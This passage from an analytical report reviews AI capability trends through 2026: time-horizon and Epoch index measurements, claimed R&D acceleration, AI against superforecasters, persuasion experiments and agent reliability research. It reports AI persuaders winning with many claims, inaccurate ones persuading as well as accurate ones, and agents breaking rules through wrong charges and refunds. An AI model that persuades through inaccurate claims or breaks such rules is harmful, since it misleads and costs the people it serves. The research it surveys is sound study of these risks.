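From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. Published estimates of the doubling time range from three months to seven, mostly because they start at different dates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while doubling every 89 days gives 17-fold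 growth.

Later estimates fall between those two. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Faisal gives 3.6 months from METR's November update, or tenfold growth per year. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had estimated the same rate, up from threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a sizable fraction of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The November figure shows no such slowdown so far.

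In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high. If horizons double every four months, they grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about six weeks. The choice of tasks can matter more. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on METR's original tasks and 214 minutes on the larger set.

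In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the slope of the chart is more reliable than any single point on it. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

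Equal proportional gains in time horizon are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the chart overstates progress in those years relative to progress since.

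The measure reached its ceiling in spring 2026. METR's original tasks ran from 1 second to 16 hours, and the larger set that replaced them still could not measure reliably beyond that. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models were failing too few. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it gave its horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another online analysis, used Mythos Preview's scores on other tests to estimate a horizon of 87 hours, which METR's tasks could not confirm or rule out.

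In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The new tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but less precisely, since, as Faisal notes, most of the human times for them are estimates. The open-ended tasks included designing evaluations that METR's own researchers could use, and METR staff judged none of the models' designs good enough. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. There are too few open-ended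 tasks to show how quickly models are improving at them, so the exponential trend covers only work that software can check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons are measured almost entirely on software work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains why a combined index is necessary. A single test can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and models improve so quickly that they soon leave the range a test can measure.

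The index links tests through the models that took more than one of them. Each model gets a capability C, and each test gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 that December. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of just under 8 points a year. Its estimate using data up to September 2026 was 14 points a year since September 2024. The public record therefore has one clear speed-up, in 2024, followed by two years of roughly steady growth.

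The two measures agree quite well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Growth of 15 points a year therefore implies a doubling every four months.

The speed-up may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data on that test and could easily have missed one.

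### Why steady progress can look sudden

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished math problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to a September 2026 report by the news site QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

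Under the formula above, a score like this can come from perfectly steady progress. Suppose capability grew by the same amount every month and took the score from 5% to 97.6% over those fourteen months. At intervals of three and a half months, the scores would be 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98%. Someone who looked only at the middle of the period would see a sudden leap, and someone who looked at the end would think progress had stalled. (The real comparison is rougher, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43.)

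ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% six weeks later. By the same formula, the rate of improvement was fairly constant, at about 1.1 units a month up to July and about 1.0 after it, where a unit is an increase of 1 in a(C − D). Three scores are too few to prove that progress was steady, but a rise from 0.5% to 63% in under six months does not require a jump in ability. The software around a model can also change its score. Astra scored 63% on the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

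Both teams had thought AI might saturate the ARC-AGI tests by 2027 or 2028, so even the faster result is only slightly ahead of what they considered possible.

Unsolved problems have no maximum score, but each is either solved or not, so a solution always looks sudden. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* reported that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi treats the proof as real and says that Anthropic has since shortened the machine-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it is an extraordinary result, but there is no earlier series of such proofs from which to calculate a trend.

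### Whether there was a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were a jump of thousands of years in explosive power per kilogram.

The clearest candidate for a jump in the public AI record is o1-preview, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. It came out in September 2024 and scored 135.9 on the Epoch index, 5.9 points above the previous best, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. At the earlier rate of just under 8 points a year, a gain of 5.9 points would have taken about nine months. It took three, so o1-preview was about six months ahead of the trend.

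How many months of progress o1-preview's gain represents depends on where the earlier trend starts. The best score rose only 4.2 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that slower rate, o1-preview's gain equaled about 21 months of progress. This is probably too high, because the period starts just after GPT-4, which was itself a large advance. Even so, 21 months is far less than the decades or centuries of progress that would mark a break in a technology's history.

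Mythos Preview is the other candidate for a discontinuity. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from index scores that the model's time horizon was 2.86 doublings above that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. At the seven-month doubling rate that held before 2024, that gain would have taken about 20 months. Several gains of that size in quick succession would be a faster trend rather than a discontinuity.

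### Whether growth is speeding up again

By late 2026, the dispute had moved to whether progress had accelerated a second time. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their conclusions on 5 November. Their main result, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

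Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons for caution that METR itself gave. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like an acceleration. Naam adds a third, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

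The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. Thezvi concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped at Mythos and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, and that the faster growth becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. OpenAI measured its own models in a similar way and found only a small increase in the rate of progress, according to Mother Jones.

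A more basic objection is that test scores may only rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a small gain in score could reflect a large one in capability, or the reverse. "Twice as fast" only makes sense if a point at the top of the index represents the same gain in capability as a point at the bottom. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because hours mean something outside the test, though Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal ratios of hours are not equal steps either. An acceleration is more believable if it appears on several scales built in different ways, and the one in 2024 appears on both the horizon chart and the Epoch index.

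### How the forecasts did

The AI Futures Project has graded the *AI 2027* scenario against events. It first estimated that progress on the quantities it could measure was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 70–90%. At 65%, the events that the scenario places in the 33 months between its publication and the end of 2027 would take until mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would finish between spring 2028 and spring 2029. These dates assume a constant ratio, but the scenario relies on AI speeding up its own development, so a small early shortfall could grow.

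Time horizons are one of the scenario's weaker predictions. Naam notes that the scenario predicted AI would handle tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas METR's figure for Astra was about a week. He argues the gap is far wider on real work inside AI companies. Kokotajlo nevertheless moved back towards his original date that autumn. Mother Jones quotes him as saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

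Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects were mostly not even in the right direction, which he conceded. This is only one forecaster, but the pattern fits their thesis, which treats capability and social effect as separate stages.

Expert panels, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people with strong forecasting records gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert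 was still substantially underestimating progress. Even close observers can be too cautious. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Agreement among experts therefore adds little weight to a forecast of slow benchmark progress.

### What the growth means for each view

AI capabilities grew from 2023 to 2026 without a discontinuity, which fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in research to increase gradually, and Alexander wrote in AI Futures Project's response that "there are no discontinuities in our model". He compared the self-improvement loop to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The superintelligence view doesn't predict a sudden break, so critics who wait for one before taking it seriously aren't testing it.

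A lasting acceleration would be much stronger evidence. A horizon that keeps doubling every four months is growing at a constant exponential rate, but the scenario requires the doubling time to keep shrinking as AI takes over more of the research. If the best public score on the Epoch index rose by 30 points between September 2026 and September 2027, twice the recent rate, and other measures showed a similar acceleration, that would considerably strengthen the superintelligence view. Another rise of about 15 points would be modest evidence against the faster versions of that view, under which the feedback should be visible by then.

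A rise of 30 points would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bottlenecks outside the laboratory limit how fast capabilities improve, though not their claim that AI's effects on society will be slow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because computing power for experiments could still become the limit.

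## Whether AI beats trained people at forecasting and persuasion

Rising test scores don't show whether AI can outperform people at a particular kind of work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In forecasting, they are most confident that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

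An AI that forecasts better than the general public doesn't contradict this prediction, and neither does one that changes people's minds on questions where they have nothing to lose. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, nevertheless lists the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. Chess rewards very fast calculation, and a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They think few real-world tasks are like this. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. They expect forecasting and persuasion to have a high "irreducible error", the error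 that remains however good the forecaster is, because events are partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit.

Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He argues that someone writing in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better than anyone before them, and later Metaculus found ways of weighting a crowd's forecasts so that it beat individuals. Alexander adds that evolution did not select for success in forecasting contests, so it would be odd if nothing could do better at them than human brains.

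Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the savanna argument ignores their premise that tools and knowledge, rather than biology, limit human ability. People forecast better than their ancestors did because they have better data and training. The irreducible error isn't fixed either, since better polling makes elections more predictable. AI may therefore both improve human forecasts and lower the irreducible error. They think forecasting itself needs only fairly simple calculation, so a trained team with simple software can extract almost all the useful information from the available evidence, and an AI's extra computing power adds little.

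They are right that Alexander misread this part, but his historical argument still holds. Each advance he lists came from a better method, and nobody has shown that teams with simple tools are the last such advance. Their answer also creates a loophole, because people who may use any AI can copy its forecast and so never do much worse than it does. Restricting people to "simple automated tools" closes the loophole only if both sides keep to that restriction.

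### The Brier score and the room left for improvement

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the candidate wins and 0.8², or 0.64, if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

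If candidates in this position really do win 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. This is the irreducible error, because nobody with the same information can expect to do better. A forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.17. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average, so it takes a lot of questions to tell a very good forecaster from a slightly better one.

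How much better AI could become than the best human forecasters is disputed. Alexander's August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3–6%. This small margin might mean that forecasting is near its limit, but Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

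Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, though the gain he has in mind is modest. If a market full of skilled forecasters gives 50% to an event that then happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62%. He would be excited by that, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that such an AI doesn't "meaningfully" outperform people. The two sides could agree on the number and still disagree about whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had failed.

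### AI against superforecasters

Three contests test the forecasting half of the prediction, and none of them quite stages the match that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

| Contest | Human side | Questions | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters working largely alone in mid-2024 | Mixed, including sport, weather and finance | About level, July 2026 |
| Metaculus professionals against bots | A team of professional forecasters | Mixed, many of them geopolitical | People ahead in all four quarters to mid-2025 |
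| Metaculus Cup | Individual entrants | Mixed, including politics, health and oil prices | AI first, second and fifth, September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Its market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates its dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. *ForecastBench* (2024) began with 17 models. In the early scores listed in *Foresight Arena* (2026), where lower is better, superforecasters averaged 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best model 0.122, even though that model could see the crowd's forecast. In the institute's 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters still ranked first, and GPT-4.5 was the best model.

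The gap between AI and superforecasters closed in 2026. Early in the year, superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Epoch AI explains that on this index, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

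The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that DeepMind's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. If they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 14% of the time. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters took part once, in mid-2024, and barely updated their forecasts. It also cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. AI systems have since answered different questions, and although the institute adjusts for difficulty, it concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, notes that the superforecasters' score rests on 521 dataset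 questions and only 57 market questions, though each group counts for half of the total.

Many questions also have little to do with geopolitics. Good Judgment's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A team of analysts has no obvious advantage on either question over a system that reads databases quickly.

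AI systems may also be relying on human judgment. GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the market prices it was given. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading systems, including Cassi's, with a rule that repeats the crowd's estimate or, for dataset questions, uses past data. On 400 past questions, only the paper's own system beat the rule by a statistically significant margin. An AI that mostly repeats the market can match expert forecasters without improving on what people collectively knew.

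The ForecastBench results therefore support rough parity between AI and skilled individuals, which is compatible with the prediction. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If the superforecasters again work alone and answer once, the round will update this comparison but won't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about teams.

### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus has run the test that best matches the prediction's wording, because it compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, written from inside the project, reports the results on a scale where zero is a tie and negative scores mean the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. Chance could plausibly explain the gap only in the fourth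 quarter of 2024. The questions changed every quarter, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that AI got worse, but the bots were clearly not catching up by mid-2025.

Those results predate the strongest current models. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. An AI won for the first time in the season that ended on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four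 startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than it appears, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and don't work as a team. It also awards the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which helps bots that can update their forecasts around the clock. But the human entrants had every reason to use AI for research, as many forecasters now do, so the result may understate how far AI would beat people working without it.

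Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose AI came third in the previous Cup. A year before writing it, the author doubted that AI could compete with the best forecasters, but changed their mind partly after seeing an AI do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs.

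Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed gives AI little advantage in forecasting because the calculation is simple. Even where their prediction holds, this reasoning is incomplete, because a forecaster also has to find the evidence. A team with a week to answer may never open a file that an AI reads in seconds. Simple tools won't close that gap if the useful facts are scattered across thousands of documents.

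By late 2026, Alexander thought AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Neither contest included a strong human team. On a rough scale he drew up in August, partly by guesswork, the best AI scored 30, professional forecasters 35 and the world's best team 40 to 50. He also reported that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

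The forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but by a much smaller margin than in 2025. It would fail if, over several months of new geopolitical questions, AI clearly beat a trained team that could use simple tools, discuss the questions and update its forecasts. Good Judgment has called for a similar live contest, with questions from real decision makers and forecasts on a public dashboard.

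### AI against debate champions and canvassers

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. The largest study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

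The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
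|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

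The AI lost its advantage and exactly matched the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and response speed. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

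Speed again mattered in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor expected it wouldn't. The debaters were clearly not near the limit of how much a text conversation can change someone's opinion. But the rules may explain part of the gap, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A campaign team could have sent far more information from a file of prepared arguments, which is the kind of simple tool the prediction allows.

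These experiments measured opinions, so they don't test the prediction, which is about actions that hurt the person who takes them. The fourth experiment came closer to testing it. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

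Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

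### Whether donating is acting against one's interest

Donating to charity is against the donor's interest in a narrow financial sense, because the donor ends up with less money. But people often give voluntarily and are glad they did. A canvasser who reminds someone that they care about children is helping them act on a value they already hold, which is very different from talking them into handing their savings to a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in April 2025 about an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity. That was more than a year before the donation result, so they did not invent the point to explain that result away. It applies even more strongly to a £1 donation.

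The donation result still shows that the AI's lead extends beyond opinions to at least one choice that cost people money. It is unknown whether the lead would grow or shrink at higher stakes. People are more careful with their savings than with a small bonus, and that caution might make both AI and human persuaders ineffective.

A better experiment would remove the charity. Researchers could give each participant £50 and let them keep it or swap it for a gamble worth £30 on average. Participants would first say which they preferred and show that they understood the odds. Those who chose the money would then be split into three groups. An AI would try to talk the first group into taking the gamble, a trained salesperson backed by a team with prepared scripts would try to persuade the second, and nobody would try to persuade the third. Nobody else would benefit from the gamble, so generosity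 couldn't explain a change of mind. The researchers could ask a month later whether participants regretted it, and could refund any losses, provided that participants didn't expect it.

The hardest decision would be whether to let the persuaders lie. Fraudsters lie, and participants in Hackenburg's experiments mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so requiring strict honesty might hide the ability that worries people. If an AI won over many more participants than the sales team under the same rules, the prediction would have failed as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. If both persuaded only a few, that would be the first direct evidence that people are as hard to talk into harming themselves as the essay assumes.

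## Whether AI agents are dependable enough to use

In the forecasting and persuasion contests, AI only had to produce numbers and text. Agents also change bookings, edit databases and spend money, so whoever deploys one bears the consequences of its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor blame unreliability for the slow arrival of useful agents, but they were still working out how to measure it when they published their essay. They and four Princeton colleagues have since proposed a method in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). It separates how often an agent succeeds from how it behaves when people run it again, when they reword a request, or when it fails.

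### Two agents that both score 70%

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that an agent described as 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and fail every time on the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on each task. None of the agent benchmarks his team looked at made this distinction.

Suppose an airline receives 1,000 refund requests (the numbers are invented). Agent A always gets 700 of them right and always gets the other 300 wrong, because they involve tickets from travel agencies. Agent B has a 70% chance of getting each request right. Once the airline has spotted A's weakness, it can send those 300 requests to its staff and leave the rest to A, which saves 70% of the work. Any of B's answers could be wrong, so staff have to check all 1,000 and redo about 300. B saves 45% of the work if checking a request takes a quarter as long as handling it, and nothing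 if checking takes 70% as long. B may also refuse one customer and pay another with an identical claim, which could bring complaints and lawsuits.

Rabanser and colleagues capture the difference with a measure they call outcome consistency. If p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's score on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average across tasks. A scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1, and B scores 0.16. But Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, and with so few runs, chance makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is. With five runs per task, B would score about 0.33 on average.

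### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results, steps and costs on repeated attempts | Five runs of every task |
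| Robustness | Coping with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy under the change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | A language model reviews the record of each run |

Predictability has two main parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. If Agent B were confident only about the requests it got right, the airline's staff could check the others, and B would be almost as useful as A.

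The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that caused a disaster in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99.

### What two years of better models changed

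The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, who talks to simulated customers and can change bookings and issue refunds.

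Accuracy rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only "five or ten percentage points", as Narayanan put it in the keynote. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The three companies' models scored similarly, which suggests the problem is industry-wide.

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. This is a serious weakness in a customer-service agent, because customers phrase things differently.

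Calibration and safety improved most. Recent models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The overall figure of five to ten points probably understates what users gained. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those two measures, which make up two ninths of the overall score, could hardly rise. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the same correct answer by a different route, which might matter to an auditor but which a customer wouldn't notice. The low outcome consistency and the trouble with reworded requests are still real failures.

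The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and leaves out products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which may behave differently. It ends before GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the newest models are more reliable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong in *New Paper*, their February 2026 summary of an earlier version with 14 models. They calculate that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line. They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% is about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That guess is plausible, but it can't be tested with two years of data from agents well short of 99%.

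They also consider whether agents might become so accurate that the pattern of their failures no longer matters. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. An agent that handled 10,000 refunds a day would make 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and one every ten days at 99.999%. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for drafts that someone reads before sending.

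Narayanan therefore argues that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision. A coding assistant lacks the last one, because a programmer reviews its work.

### Why errors add up, and what recovery changes

A small error rate per step can produce a high failure rate on a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.5% per step.

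The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Suppose it still makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and fixes half of them. Its effective error rate falls to 2.5%, and it completes the 20-step task 60% of the time. If it fixes four out of five, it succeeds 82% of the time. Noticing and fixing more mistakes can therefore greatly improve results on long tasks, even if the agent makes just as many.

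Cotra made a similar argument in her debate with Narayanan. Discrimination measures whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures, and the lack of progress on it in GAIA counts against her argument, at least up to mid-2026. The evidence is indirect, though, because the agents rated themselves after finishing, whereas recovery depends on noticing a mistake in time to correct it.

Agents also can't fix every mistake. A programming agent can run its code, see an error and try again, but an agent that has bought the wrong plane ticket may be unable to get the money back. Narayanan told Cotra that this explained a lot of the difference between agents that worked and agents that didn't. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops online, because a flawed report does much less harm than a bad purchase.

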